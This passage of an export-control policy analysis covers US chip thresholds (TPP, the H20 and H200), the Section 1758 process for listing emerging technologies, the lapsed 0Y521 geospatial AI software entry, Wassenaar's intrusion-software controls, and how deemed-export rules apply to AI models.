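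The density test counters a different redesign, in which a manufacturer splits a chip into smaller ones. If the H100 were cut into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below 4,800, and a customer could combine the four on one board. But each would also have a quarter of the die area, so its density would still be 19.4 and it would remain controlled under 3A090.a. The density test applies only above a minimum TPP, so a tenth of an H100, with a TPP of 1,583, would fall outside the entry however dense it was.

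Customers can also pool H20s. Seven together exceed one H100's TPP, and the H20 kept the H100's transfer rate of 900 gigabytes per second, which the entry no longer measured. This is the cluster problem GAO described in 2000. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that chip controls assume governments can stop buyers from combining weaker chips or renting stronger ones through the cloud, but provide no way to do either. BIS has since tried to address rented chips. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), adds up TPP across a data centre and sets a limit of 12,000,000, or about 758 H100s, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

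### The H20 and H200 since 2025

In April 2025 the Trump administration halted exports of the H20 to China, although the chip was below the thresholds. Nvidia disclosed that the licence requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its transfer rate to other chips, or a combination of the two. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that three months after the halt, the administration assured Nvidia that shipments could resume.

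Those criteria point to mismeasurement. TPP is a suitable measure for training a model, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. When a trained model generates an answer, the chip has to read the weights from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often limits how fast it can run the model. The H20 can move about 4,000 gigabytes per second to and from memory, against 3,350 for the H100. It can therefore be competitive at running models with only 15 per cent of the H100's TPP. As developers used more computing to run models, through long chains of reasoning and teams of software agents, TPP became a worse measure of a chip's value.

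The older computer measure, adjusted peak performance, would have done worse. The H20's peak rate for 64-bit arithmetic is about 1 teraflop, which gives it a score of 0.3, less than half the 2006 threshold. BIS stopped counting arithmetic on numbers shorter than 64 bits in 2006 because it inflated the scores of cheap processors. It had to count this arithmetic again in 2022 because AI models mostly use it. Both decisions were reasonable, because the first measure was meant to find machines for weapons simulation and the second to find machines for AI.

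The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100, and so nearly seven times the H20's TPP, and its memory is faster than either chip's. According to the law firm Pillsbury, President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25 per cent fee to the US government. BIS put the policy into effect in January 2026 without changing the thresholds in 3A090. The H200 still needs a licence, but officials now consider applications case by case instead of presuming they will refuse them.

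BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits this treatment to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule's examples are Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. By AMD's specifications, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second, so BIS appears to have set the limits to fit products it had already decided to allow. The memory limit fills the gap that the H20 exposed, but it only affects how officials review an application.

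Most of the other conditions do not concern a chip's performance. A company's total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States, and exports may not delay American orders. The Chinese buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely. These conditions suggest the government's aim had shifted from keeping a level of computing power out of China to keeping China behind the United States. That aim implies a threshold that changes over time, and BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, said in the bureau's announcement that controls "should evolve with changes in technology".

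Permission did not lead to steady trade. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that exports of the H200 to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China also required import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. Each company was thought to have US permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

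Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in the third quarter. It then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) adds that the company left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next forecast. The chip's TPP did not change during this time, so exporters can use TPP to determine whether to apply for a licence, but it is a poor guide to what either government will allow.

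### Why the number was workable

Despite these failures, exporters and officials have seldom had to argue about a chip's total processing performance (TPP). The manufacturer fixes it when making the chip, and it is the same for every buyer. Because TPP is a theoretical maximum, an engineer can calculate it from the design without running any software, and nobody can lower it by testing the chip badly.

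A chip's performance figure is also easy to check. Under the January 2026 rule, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the specifications of every shipment to China before export, but it can do this by testing a sample of its own choosing from each batch. The laboratory must have no financial interest in the sale. Sampling is enough because the chips in a batch are built to be alike, and any competent laboratory would detect a wrong figure.

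Ansari describes computing power as detectable because large installations need a great deal of electricity, excludable because governments can restrict access to the chips, and quantifiable because operations per second are easy to count. Regulators have similarly counted the operations used to train AI models, although this measures the developer's input rather than what a customer receives.

The redesigns were also easy to see because Nvidia published the A800's transfer rate and the H20's speed. BIS could tell which condition each chip avoided and by how much, and could write the next rule accordingly. Nvidia and BIS disagreed about where the threshold should be, but both used the same published specifications.

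## How a new technology gets onto a control list

BIS could tighten its chip control within about a year because it already had an entry to revise. When no entry describes a technology, officials first have to notice it, agree that it matters and define it. In the United States, a 2018 law sets out a process for this.

### Section 1758

Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as 50 U.S.C. 4817, deals with "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and that certain older controls do not already cover. The act defines neither adjective. Roughly, an emerging technology is still in development and a foundational one is already in production. The procedure works like this:

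1. The President leads a standing process in which the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments, with other agencies as needed, identify candidates. They use public and classified information, findings from reviews of foreign investment, and advice from Commerce's advisory committees.
2. The agencies take into account the technology's development in other countries, the effect a control may have on its development in the United States, and how well a control would limit its spread abroad.
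3. The public gets notice and a period for comment.
4. Commerce sets the control. At a minimum, and with some exceptions, it must require a licence for countries under a US embargo. Arms embargoes count, so this includes China.
5. The State Department proposes the technology to the relevant multilateral regime, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement.
6. If the regime has not listed the technology within three years, officials may decide whether national security still justifies a control by the United States alone.

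The factors in the second step concern whether a control would work and what drawbacks it would have. None of them measures the harm a technology could do. An agency considers harm only through the requirement that the technology be essential to national security, and the law supplies no test for that. An agency could therefore follow every step without stating the level of performance at which a technology becomes dangerous.

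Commerce may also impose interim controls, for example through an is-informed letter. It cited this power in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Read literally, the power lets Commerce act before it has written a permanent rule, but only on technology that the agencies have already identified.

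Export control offices have to get much of their technical knowledge from outside. BIS has technical advisory committees for this purpose, with members from industry, universities and government. Section 1758 assigned one of them, now called the Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee, to identify technologies that might develop over the next five or ten years. It should meet at least every 120 days, and at least half its members should hold security clearances so they can see classified material.

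The committee started slowly. Commerce began recruiting members in August 2018, but the committee did not meet under its new mandate until May 2020, according to *Unfinished Business* (Rafaelof, 2021), a staff report for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. By June 2021, the committee had met only twice more and had reached no apparent conclusions.

Public comments can supply some of the same knowledge. In September 2022 BIS requested comments on automated peptide synthesizers, machines that assemble short chains of amino acids. According to the National Law Review, it received five, and one commenter argued that the machines are not a viable way to make toxins, apart from a minor group called conotoxins. This kind of objection is useful because it questions whether the item can do what the government fears, which a laboratory can test.

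### Fourteen categories, thirty-seven technologies

BIS first asked the public for ideas in November 2018. It named 14 broad categories, with 45 examples, and asked how to identify the specific technologies within them that warranted control. The categories included biotechnology, quantum computing, robotics and AI. The AI category had 11 examples, among them "computer vision", "natural language processing" and "AI chipsets". An exporter could not have used these headings to classify a product, because none came with a control parameter and natural language processing alone covered both spam filters and the predecessors of today's chatbots. The request drew 246 responses.

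Two and a half years later, Rafaelof concluded that Commerce had "failed to carry out its responsibilities". BIS had neither finished a list nor explained its method for making one. The delay also affected foreign investment, because investors must notify the government of certain deals involving listed technologies. BIS had controlled 24 chemical and biological items as emerging technologies in June 2020, but these came from negotiations with other countries and seemed unrelated to the 14 categories.

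BIS answered that September. Pelter (2021), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, the prepared statement of the bureau's acting head, reported that it had identified 37 emerging technologies since the act and added them all to the CCL. It had never planned a separate list. Pelter gave several reasons for the pace:

- The agencies that fund or carry out advanced research often have no part in export control, so BIS had to bring them in.
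- Officials struggle to specify a technology while it is still unclear which lines of research will succeed.
- Other countries, including China, are often close behind or level, and a control by the United States alone would then achieve little.

Pelter pointed to satellites as an example of what a country can lose by imposing controls alone. In 1999 the United States began treating commercial spacecraft as munitions, while other countries continued to license them as dual-use items. The US share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from an average of 63 per cent in 1996–98 to an average of 41 per cent in 2002–05. One company told BIS that foreign customers avoided American parts and that "we are the supplier of last choice". Some of the fall may have had other causes, and companies that wanted looser rules had a reason to blame the controls for lost sales. Still, the case makes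 it easier to understand why officials preferred to wait for other countries.

But Pelter's own figures support part of the criticism. The multilateral regimes also controlled 36 of the 37 technologies, and BIS had been adding new technologies through those regimes long before 2018. Section 1758 had therefore mostly relabeled work that would have gone ahead anyway. The commission's demand for a list was less convincing, because a quick list made up of the 2018 headings would have been unusable. Pelter was right to insist on "specific technical parameters" that exporters could apply and other governments could adopt. Export Compliance Daily (2021) reported that at the hearing Pelter offered to look for ways to speed up but would not give up on multilateral agreement.

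In *Commerce Control List* (2022), a proposed rule on four marine toxins, BIS acknowledged that sorting technologies into emerging and foundational had sometimes delayed controls. The toxins were hard to classify because they occur in nature, but new methods had made them easier to isolate and purify. BIS decided to stop drawing the distinction and to call everything it identified under the law a "Section 1758 technology".

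### The AI entry of January 2020

Only one of the 37 technologies appears to have lacked multilateral backing, and it was a piece of AI software. BIS controlled it in January 2020 under 0Y521, a holding category created in 2012 for items that no existing entry describes. The Y is a placeholder for the product group letter, so software goes under 0D521. Commerce can add an item if the Defense and State departments agree that it may provide a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy justifies the control.

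According to BIS's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), a classification in this category expires after one year, and the item becomes EAR99, unless BIS extends the classification or moves the item to a permanent entry. BIS can extend it twice, by a year each time, if the government has proposed the control to the relevant regime. Any extension beyond that requires the head of BIS to determine that it is in the national interest.

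The 2020 entry covered software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, then the standard kind of network for recognising images, to analyse geospatial imagery and point clouds. A point cloud is a set of measured points that maps a surface. The software had to do all of the following:

- give the user a graphical interface for picking out objects, such as vehicles or houses, as positive and negative examples
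- adjust the positive examples to a common scale, colour and rotation
- train the network to detect the object from the examples
- use the trained network to find the object in imagery by matching rotational patterns

This looks like a description of one product, and it may have been. The holding category allows an entry to identify an item by its model number. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control on a Type of Machine Learning* (2020), most 0Y521 items come to the government's attention when someone requests an official classification and the reviewers find that no existing entry controls the item adequately. Another law firm, Squire Patton Boggs (2020), thought this had happened here and that the software had previously been EAR99.

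If the lawyers were right, the drafters could list the features of a finished product without defining AI or measuring how well the software worked. None of the four conditions sets a level of accuracy, so a program that found one tank in ten met the description as fully as one that found them all. Drafters cannot write such a list for a general-purpose model, which can help with satellite images, tax returns and poetry through the same text box. A dangerous model differs from a harmless one mostly in how well it performs.

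Even this narrow entry left exporters with questions. Akin Gump noted that the regulations did not define "geospatial", which might cover only satellite and aircraft images, or might extend to car sensors, crop monitoring and phone video with location data. Matching "rotational patterns" could mean recognising an object from different angles, which may be a common feature of image recognition software. A developer could also take software outside the entry by removing the graphical interface or changing the type of network. In October 2020, nine months after the rule, Google researchers showed that a transformer, the design behind modern language models, could match the best convolutional networks at recognising images. Software that trained only transformers was outside the entry, regardless of what it could detect in images.

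BIS used the older category instead of section 1758, although the AI request of 2018 was still open. Akin Gump suspected that officials wanted an immediate worldwide control and that they believed section 1758 required them to publish a proposal first. The new rule took effect on the day it was published, and comments were taken afterwards. It required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, and for releasing the source code to most foreign employees in the United States, even if they had written it.

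The control then ran out of time, although the US government had proposed it to the Wassenaar Arrangement within the first year. The members did not formally convene in 2020 because of the pandemic, and their limited talks in 2021 left too little time for the proposal. BIS's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) extended the control a second time, until 6 January 2023. The arrangement held its first plenary since 2019 only five weeks before that date, according to its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022).

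The software has probably been EAR99 ever since. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, which reproduces the regulations as of June 2026, still lists the entry with its January 2023 end date and shows no later extension. Being listed does not mean a control is still in force, since the same table includes an epoxy for hiding components from X-ray imaging with an end date in 2016.

BIS had earlier used the holding category more successfully for equipment to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. It put the equipment there while it worked with the Nuclear Suppliers Group on a multilateral control, then moved it to a permanent entry in April 2018, about 20 months after the temporary control began. Tritium equipment has few civilian buyers and an obvious link to weapons, which must have made agreement easier than it would be for image software.

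### Wassenaar's calendar and Russia's veto

Once a proposal to control a technology reaches the Wassenaar Arrangement, it enters a yearly cycle. If it fails at one December plenary, it normally has to wait for the next.

At the December 2025 plenary in Vienna, Wassenaar Arrangement members revised entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, according to the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that no longer had military significance. The chair's summary does not mention quantum computers, chipmaking equipment or AI.

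Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have found it much harder to reach consensus on the most contested technologies. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a review of 2025, says a Russian veto blocked several proposed additions to the control list. WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) reported that officials from the United States and the European Union had discussed removing Russia from the arrangement or carrying on without it, an idea known as "Wassenaar minus one". Russia was still a member at the end of 2025.

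Governments have instead copied the blocked proposals into their national lists. In September 2024 BIS added entries for quantum computers, advanced chipmaking equipment and related technology, and created a licence exception for exports to countries with equivalent controls. The quantum entry shows that drafters can set a numerical threshold even for a new, fast-moving technology. It starts at 34 working qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and combines their number with an error rate, so a small machine is covered only if it makes very few errors, while a larger one can make more.

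The European Union followed with an updated list that took effect on 15 November 2025, according to the law firm Shibolet's *Developments in Global Trade Controls*. The list included quantum computers and chipmaking equipment that Wassenaar had not agreed to control. SIPRI reports that a growing number of states have also controlled items without Wassenaar's agreement.

Parallel controls preserve much of the coordination because governments start from texts their experts have already discussed at Wassenaar. But the controls bind only the countries that adopt them, and no plenary keeps the texts aligned when one government changes its version. Parallel controls on AI models would reach American and European developers more easily than Chinese ones, since China is not a member of Wassenaar or of the group that copies its drafts.

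### Months for a rule, weeks for a model

The intervals below start and end at different stages, so they are a rough guide to speed and not a ranking.

| Technology | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marine toxins | US proposal, May 2022 | Final US rule, January 2023 | 8 months |
| Quantum and chipmaking items | US control, September 2024 | EU control, November 2025 | 14 months |
| Tritium equipment | Temporary US control, August 2016 | Permanent US entry, April 2018 | 20 months |
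| Geospatial AI software | Temporary US control, January 2020 | End date with no permanent entry, January 2023 | 36 months |

The toxins were added to the control list fastest. BIS took eight months from publishing a proposal to completing the controls in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions From 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings* (2023). That does not include the time officials spent on the subject before the proposal.

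AI developers release models much faster than this. Customers were already using Anthropic's Fable 5 when Commerce sent its letter on 12 June 2026. Another American developer announced its next generation of models on 26 June, and Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3 in July. Within seven weeks, three developers had released new models or given them to selected partners, whereas the toxin rule took nearly five times as long.

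The gap matters less if an entry has a suitable control parameter, because the entry then covers later products without a new rule. BIS's 2023 chip thresholds, for example, applied to chips that nobody had yet designed. The effect of the gap also depends on how soon the entry's description goes out of date. An eight-month wait does not make the entry for nodularin, one of the four toxins, less accurate, because the molecule does not change. The geospatial entry, however, named a type of neural network that had a serious rival within the entry's first year.

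Commerce avoided the wait in its letter to Anthropic by naming two models, without having to describe a class of models. The letter therefore placed no licence requirement on the models that the other developer announced two weeks later. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could use the 0Y521 category to publish a threshold for all developers, but officials would first have to decide what to measure.

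## Intrusion software: an earlier attempt to control a capability that defenders also need

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control exports of tools for breaking into computers. The United States needed more than eight years to bring a workable version into force, because people who defend computers use much the same techniques as people who attack them.

### What Wassenaar added in 2013

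*Statement of Kevin J. Wolf* (Wolf, 2016), a Commerce Department official's testimony to Congress, says the members had in mind products like the commercial hacking software of Hacking Team in Italy, Gamma (FinFisher) in Germany and Vupen in France. No multilateral regime had tried to control offensive cyber tools before. Privacy advocates supported the controls because repressive governments could use such products against their critics. According to the law and policy site Just Security, experts involved in the negotiations said they wanted to curb the trade in systems such as large commercial surveillance programs. They did not mean to control exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw in other software), which security researchers often use legitimately.

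The entries depend on a two-part definition of "intrusion software". The software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. It must also either extract or change data, or alter how a program normally runs so that the program follows instructions from outside. The definition excludes debuggers and software for tracking a company's own equipment, among other things.

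The members did not control intrusion software itself. They controlled the following instead, under the numbers the items now have on the CCL:

| Entry | What it covered in the 2013 version |
|---|---|
| 4A005 | Equipment specially designed or modified to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software |
| 4D004 | Software specially designed or modified for the same purposes |
| 4E001.c | Technology for developing intrusion software |

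For example, 4D004 covers the console that a police force uses to send spyware to a phone and control it remotely, but not the spyware itself. Wolf explains that anyone with an infected device could otherwise unknowingly become an exporter, perhaps by forwarding an infected email to someone abroad.

This was a sensible way to protect the victims of hacking. But the technology paragraph covered unpublished information about how to develop intrusion software, so an explanation of how to write the code might need a licence even though the code itself was not controlled. Security researchers routinely exchange such explanations.

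### The 2015 proposal and the objections

BIS worried that the technology paragraph might damage American cyber defence, so it took what Wolf calls the "unprecedented step" of publishing Wassenaar entries as a proposal instead of a final rule. BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no exemptions. By default, officials would have refused a licence for any item that had or supported "zero-day" exploits, which use flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about, or rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence. For most other licence applications, they would have considered national security and foreign policy, including human rights.

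Some researchers had objected before BIS published anything. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, accepted the aim of protecting activists and dissidents but argued that the definitions would harm research and defensive software. They offered alternative wording. BIS then received more than 260 comments on its proposal, virtually all of them negative. As Wolf summarises them, commenters expected the rule to affect several kinds of ordinary work:

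- Vulnerability reports: a company that learns of a flaw often needs a detailed exchange with the finder about how an attacker could use it. Many finders are self-taught and unknown to the company until then.
- Penetration tests, in which a client pays a team to attack its systems: the team's tools must evade detection and extract data, as a real attacker's would, and the team often writes new ones during the job.
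- Defensive products: software that recovers an infected computer interacts with the malware to regain control, and some patching software bypasses protections and changes how programs run.
- Work with foreign colleagues: companies rely on experts around the world to analyse new threats quickly, and a licence application would delay them.

Katie Moussouris, then at HackerOne, which runs programs that reward people for reporting flaws, told SC Media that the text would be "a dragnet, sweeping in all the useful tools". But she called the motive "noble", according to The Parallax's *Uncertain future for Wassenaar 'cyberweapons' agreement under Trump*.

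The negotiators intended the entries to be narrow, but this did not answer the objections, because exporters have to comply with the text. A better reply was that the entries did not cover published software and research. But this does little for someone who has found an unfixed flaw, since publishing the details would also inform attackers. Wolf acknowledged that security professionals and export control agencies had understood the same terms differently, and told Congress in January 2016 that BIS would not finalise the rule as proposed.

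### The exclusions of 2017

The United States sought to renegotiate the Wassenaar text with the other members rather than keep it and soften it with licence exceptions. In March 2016 the Commerce Secretary, Penny Pritzker, told industry groups that the United States had proposed removing the control on technology for developing intrusion software, according to the law firm Wiggin's *United States to renegotiate controls on intrusion software*. *Administration to seek to renegotiate controversial cybersecurity export control*, from the law firm Alston & Bird, quotes Representative Jim Langevin as saying there was no way to read the plain language without catching many important security products.

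The members kept the technology control but changed the text in three ways in December 2017, according to BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2021):

- "Command and control" replaced "operation" and "communication with" in the equipment and software entries. A recovery tool may communicate with malware, but it isn't meant to run an attack.
- The software entry no longer applied to products limited to providing updates that the system's owner or administrator authorises.
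- The technology entry no longer applied to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".

The last change depends on who receives the information and why. Vulnerability disclosure means identifying a flaw, reporting it to the people or organisations responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them. The purpose must be to resolve the flaw. Incident response means exchanging necessary information with the same kinds of people or organisations to deal with a security incident.

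Virus Bulletin welcomed the result in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017), as did Moussouris, who had advised the US government on the reform. During the talks, Microsoft had asked the members to replace or substantially change the definition of intrusion software, which it considered the main problem. None of the three changes did so.

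### The US rule and its licence exception

BIS published its new rule in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022. The rule has a broad licence requirement, but a new licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), removes the need for a licence in most cases. eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* sets out the conditions, which work roughly like this for intrusion-software items:

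| Recipient | Does the exception apply? |
|---|---|
| A private company in Japan | Yes |
| A bank, insurer, hospital or US subsidiary in China | Yes |
| Another private company in China | Only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
| A Chinese government body, or someone acting for one | No |
| Anyone in Iran or North Korea | No |

Exporters cannot use the exception for any recipient if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer system without its owner's permission.

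BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) shows that whether training needs a licence can depend on who attends. An American company may train the cyber defenders of a business partner in a country such as China without a licence, but it may need one for the same lesson if a few of that country's officials also attend. To decide whether training qualifies as disclosure or incident response, BIS considers who receives it, why, what the trainer releases and what the recipients will do with it.

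The new rule received only 12 comments. That suggests the changes had met most of the earlier objections, although some critics may have tired of the subject. One company complained that researchers would have to check a person's government ties before talking to them. In its final rule in the Federal Register (2022), BIS agreed that exporters would sometimes have to do this but kept the requirement, because otherwise governments could obtain the tools through people acting on their behalf. It also declined to extend the exclusions to research not connected to fixing a particular flaw.

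BIS also closed a loophole in the same rule. A company could have added encryption to a hacking tool, which would have moved the tool to an encryption entry with its own licence exception. BIS barred the use of that exception too when the exporter knows the tool will be used without authorisation.

There is little public evidence of how well the controls have worked. BIS predicted 170 additional licence applications a year, a small number given the industry's fear of sweeping controls, but the forecast doesn't show how many companies applied or gave up a sale. The European Union adopted the 2013 entries at the end of 2014, and in 2023 prosecutors in Munich charged four former FinFisher managers with selling surveillance software to Turkey without the necessary licence. The case supports the human-rights argument for the controls because they gave prosecutors an offence to charge, but if the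 allegation is true, the licence requirement did not prevent the sale.

The United States used a different method against the best-known spyware company. In November 2021 BIS added Israel's NSO Group to the Entity List, saying that foreign governments had used its spyware against journalists and activists, among others. The listing restricted exports to NSO based on evidence about the company's conduct, so BIS did not need to define intrusion software.

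### Is a general model "specially designed"?

Suppose an American developer has a general-purpose model that can find flaws in software and write working exploits. If the model counts as software, the relevant entry is 4D004, which covers only software specially designed or modified for the "generation", delivery, or command and control of intrusion software.

The argument for control starts with the word "generation". A model that writes an exploit able to defeat a device's protections is, fairly literally, generating intrusion software. If the developer trained it on exploit-writing tasks, that training may have given it properties peculiarly responsible for this function, which is the first part of the definition of "specially designed". The developer might also have "modified" the model for this purpose.

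The argument against is that the developer built a product for many kinds of work, and that possible misuse does not make it specially designed. BIS's guidance supports this reading. It says 4D004 covers penetration-testing tools specially designed or modified to launch exploits or other intrusion software, but not scanners that find flaws without exploiting them or testing tools not designed to avoid detection.

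For a general-purpose model, the argument against control seems stronger. This holds even if the model is very good at exploits, because 4D004 has no performance threshold. A version that a company had trained further to attack protected systems would probably be treated differently, even if it were less capable than the general model.

The software around a model may be easier to classify than the model itself. An evaluation team might build a program that connects a model to hacking tools, launches the exploits the model writes and directs them on a test network. That program could fall under 4D004 even if the model does not. ACE would probably allow an American team to share the program with Britain's AI Security Institute, but not with a Chinese government laboratory.

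If an agency treated the weights as technology, 4E001.c would be the more relevant entry, and the agency would have to decide whether the weights are "necessary" for developing intrusion software. A developer could argue that they aren't, because people wrote intrusion software long before such models existed. One could counter that the weights may be necessary for a particular exploit that nobody has managed to write without them. Neither reading fits the entry well, because it was written for know-how that one expert passes to another.

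### Does the model's output count as controlled technology?

The model's answers are easier to sort under BIS's guidance than the model itself:

| Output | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| A report that a program has a flaw | Outside the cyber entries |
| A working exploit | Outside the cyber entries |
| An unpublished explanation of how to develop an exploit | 4E001.c, unless an exclusion applies |
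| A program built to deliver exploits or direct them | 4D004 |

The regulations do not cover published material, which a model's explanations often repeat. A developer could rely on this exclusion when the model explains a textbook technique, but not when it explains a flaw it has just discovered, because nobody has published anything about that flaw.

The intrusion software rules are an odd fit for AI because they control the explanation of how to make an exploit but not the working exploit, which is more useful to someone with little skill. The drafters had good reason to leave exploits uncontrolled, and a person who received the know-how still had to write the exploit. A user of a capable model can ask for the finished code, although other rules, such as those on military items, might still apply to it.

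### Does the disclosure exclusion cover the model?

The exclusion can cover some uses of a model. If a company asks a model to examine the company's own program and explain a flaw so that its engineers can fix it, the explanation goes to the people responsible for the repair, and its purpose is to help them make that repair. BIS says the exclusion covers the whole process of identifying, reporting and analysing a vulnerability, so a developer can reasonably argue that it covers the model's explanation.

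General access to the model is much harder to fit into the exclusion. A customer may want to study flaws in other people's software or practise for a job in security. BIS says that 4D004 software does not qualify merely because it increases a customer's expertise or improves the customer's security in general. The note that excludes disclosure applies only to technology, and exporters of software have to rely on the conditions in ACE. Even a programme that gives a model only to professional defenders might therefore fall partly outside the exclusion.

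The 2015 objection returned after Commerce required licences for Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026. Security leaders asked Commerce to lift the controls, which they said put defenders at a disadvantage, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. An exclusion like the one from 2017 would help some of these defenders, but only if the developer could identify them.

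### When the technical act is the same

The 2017 drafters distinguished defence from attack by recipient and purpose. A more precise description of the software could not have separated the two, since a realistic security test has to do what an attacker does. The change removed most of the opposition while keeping a control on companies that sell hacking systems to governments. As a result, an exporter cannot classify the information from its technical content alone. An explanation of a flaw may need a licence if it goes to a curious colleague abroad, even though the same explanation is excluded when it goes to the engineer who will fix it.

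A human researcher who reports a flaw to a software company usually knows who the company is, and the company's role makes the purpose fairly clear. A hosted model, however, receives requests from strangers, and an attacker can claim to be repairing a program as easily as the program's owner can. A developer could verify customers' identities and ask for proof that they control the system they want to test. But these checks would exclude many of the self-taught researchers whom commenters wanted to protect in 2015.

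A capability evaluation does not solve this problem, because a model gets the same score whether its next user is a defender or an attacker. The score could help an agency decide which models are capable enough to justify customer checks. But the developer would still need evidence about each user to apply an exclusion like the one for vulnerability disclosure, and it cannot collect that evidence once anyone can download the weights.

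## When sharing knowledge or access counts as an export

A developer needs a licence for a controlled item only when exporting it. A machine tool export is easy to recognise because the tool crosses a border. But a foreign person can gain knowledge during a conversation in California, and someone in Toronto can use an AI model that stays on a server in Virginia. US rules treat the conversation as an export if it conveys controlled technology. Whether using the model is also an export has been disputed since June 2026.

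### Export, release and deemed export

BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (Part 734 of the US rules) defines "export" in two ways that matter for AI. The first is shipping or transmitting an item out of the United States, for example by parcel or email. The second is releasing or otherwise transferring technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which BIS calls a deemed export. Deemed exports do not include object code, the form of a program that a machine runs. A company can therefore give a foreign employee in Texas a compiled program without exporting anything, but showing that employee the source code is an export.

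A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives them in a spoken or written exchange. There is no release if a visitor walks past a machine and learns nothing about how to make it. Anyone who hands over a password or decryption key, knowing that it will give access to controlled technology, needs the same permission as someone who hands over the technology.

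A deemed export counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer who was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen is therefore treated as Canadian, while a Canadian citizen who later became a permanent resident of China is treated as Chinese. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explains that the rule does not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents of the United States. A company needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same technology to that country, so most deemed exports do not require one.

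### Published information and fundamental research

Published technology and software are not subject to the regulations. Unclassified material counts as published once someone makes it available to the public without restricting its further dissemination, and posting it on a public website is enough. An open-weight model therefore stops being subject to the regulations when its developer posts the weights, however dangerous the model is. Publication removes more controls than an EAR99 classification does, because most catch-all controls apply only to items subject to the regulations, which EAR99 items still are. BIS can still restrict what Americans do to support foreign weapons programmes, because that rule applies to their conduct rather than to the item.

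*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that because nobody can recall published weights, export controls have to work at some other point.

The term "open-weight" covers several arrangements, and some may not count as publication. A developer that sends weights only to approved researchers who promise not to pass them on has not published them, because it has restricted their dissemination. A public download whose licence forbids certain uses but allows copying is less clear, but it probably counts as publication because the licence restricts only how the weights are used.

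BIS has also made exceptions to the exclusion. Published encryption software remains subject to the regulations unless its source code meets certain conditions. Files posted online that are ready to go into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool to make a gun also remain subject to them. Weights resemble the gun files in that a machine can use them on behalf of a person who couldn't have produced them. BIS could write a similar exception for weights above some level of capability. This would restrain American developers but do little about a Chinese model like Kimi K3.

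A separate exclusion covers technology and software that result from fundamental research, if the researchers intend to publish them. Fundamental research here means work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish, and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. A university group that plans to release a model it trained can therefore share the weights with foreign students before the release.

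The exclusion ends if the group decides to keep the weights private, even for safety reasons. If the group withholds the weights because it discovers that its model is good at designing toxins, they become subject to the regulations. Giving a copy to a foreign student is then a deemed export if the weights count as technology or source code. The group would have had no such obligations if it had published the weights. The exclusion also covers only what the research produces, so controlled technology that a company lends to the group stays controlled.

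### One engineer and four kinds of access

If a laboratory in San Francisco employs an engineer who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, the export requirements depend on whether the engineer handles a model's weights, its code, the running model or its answers.

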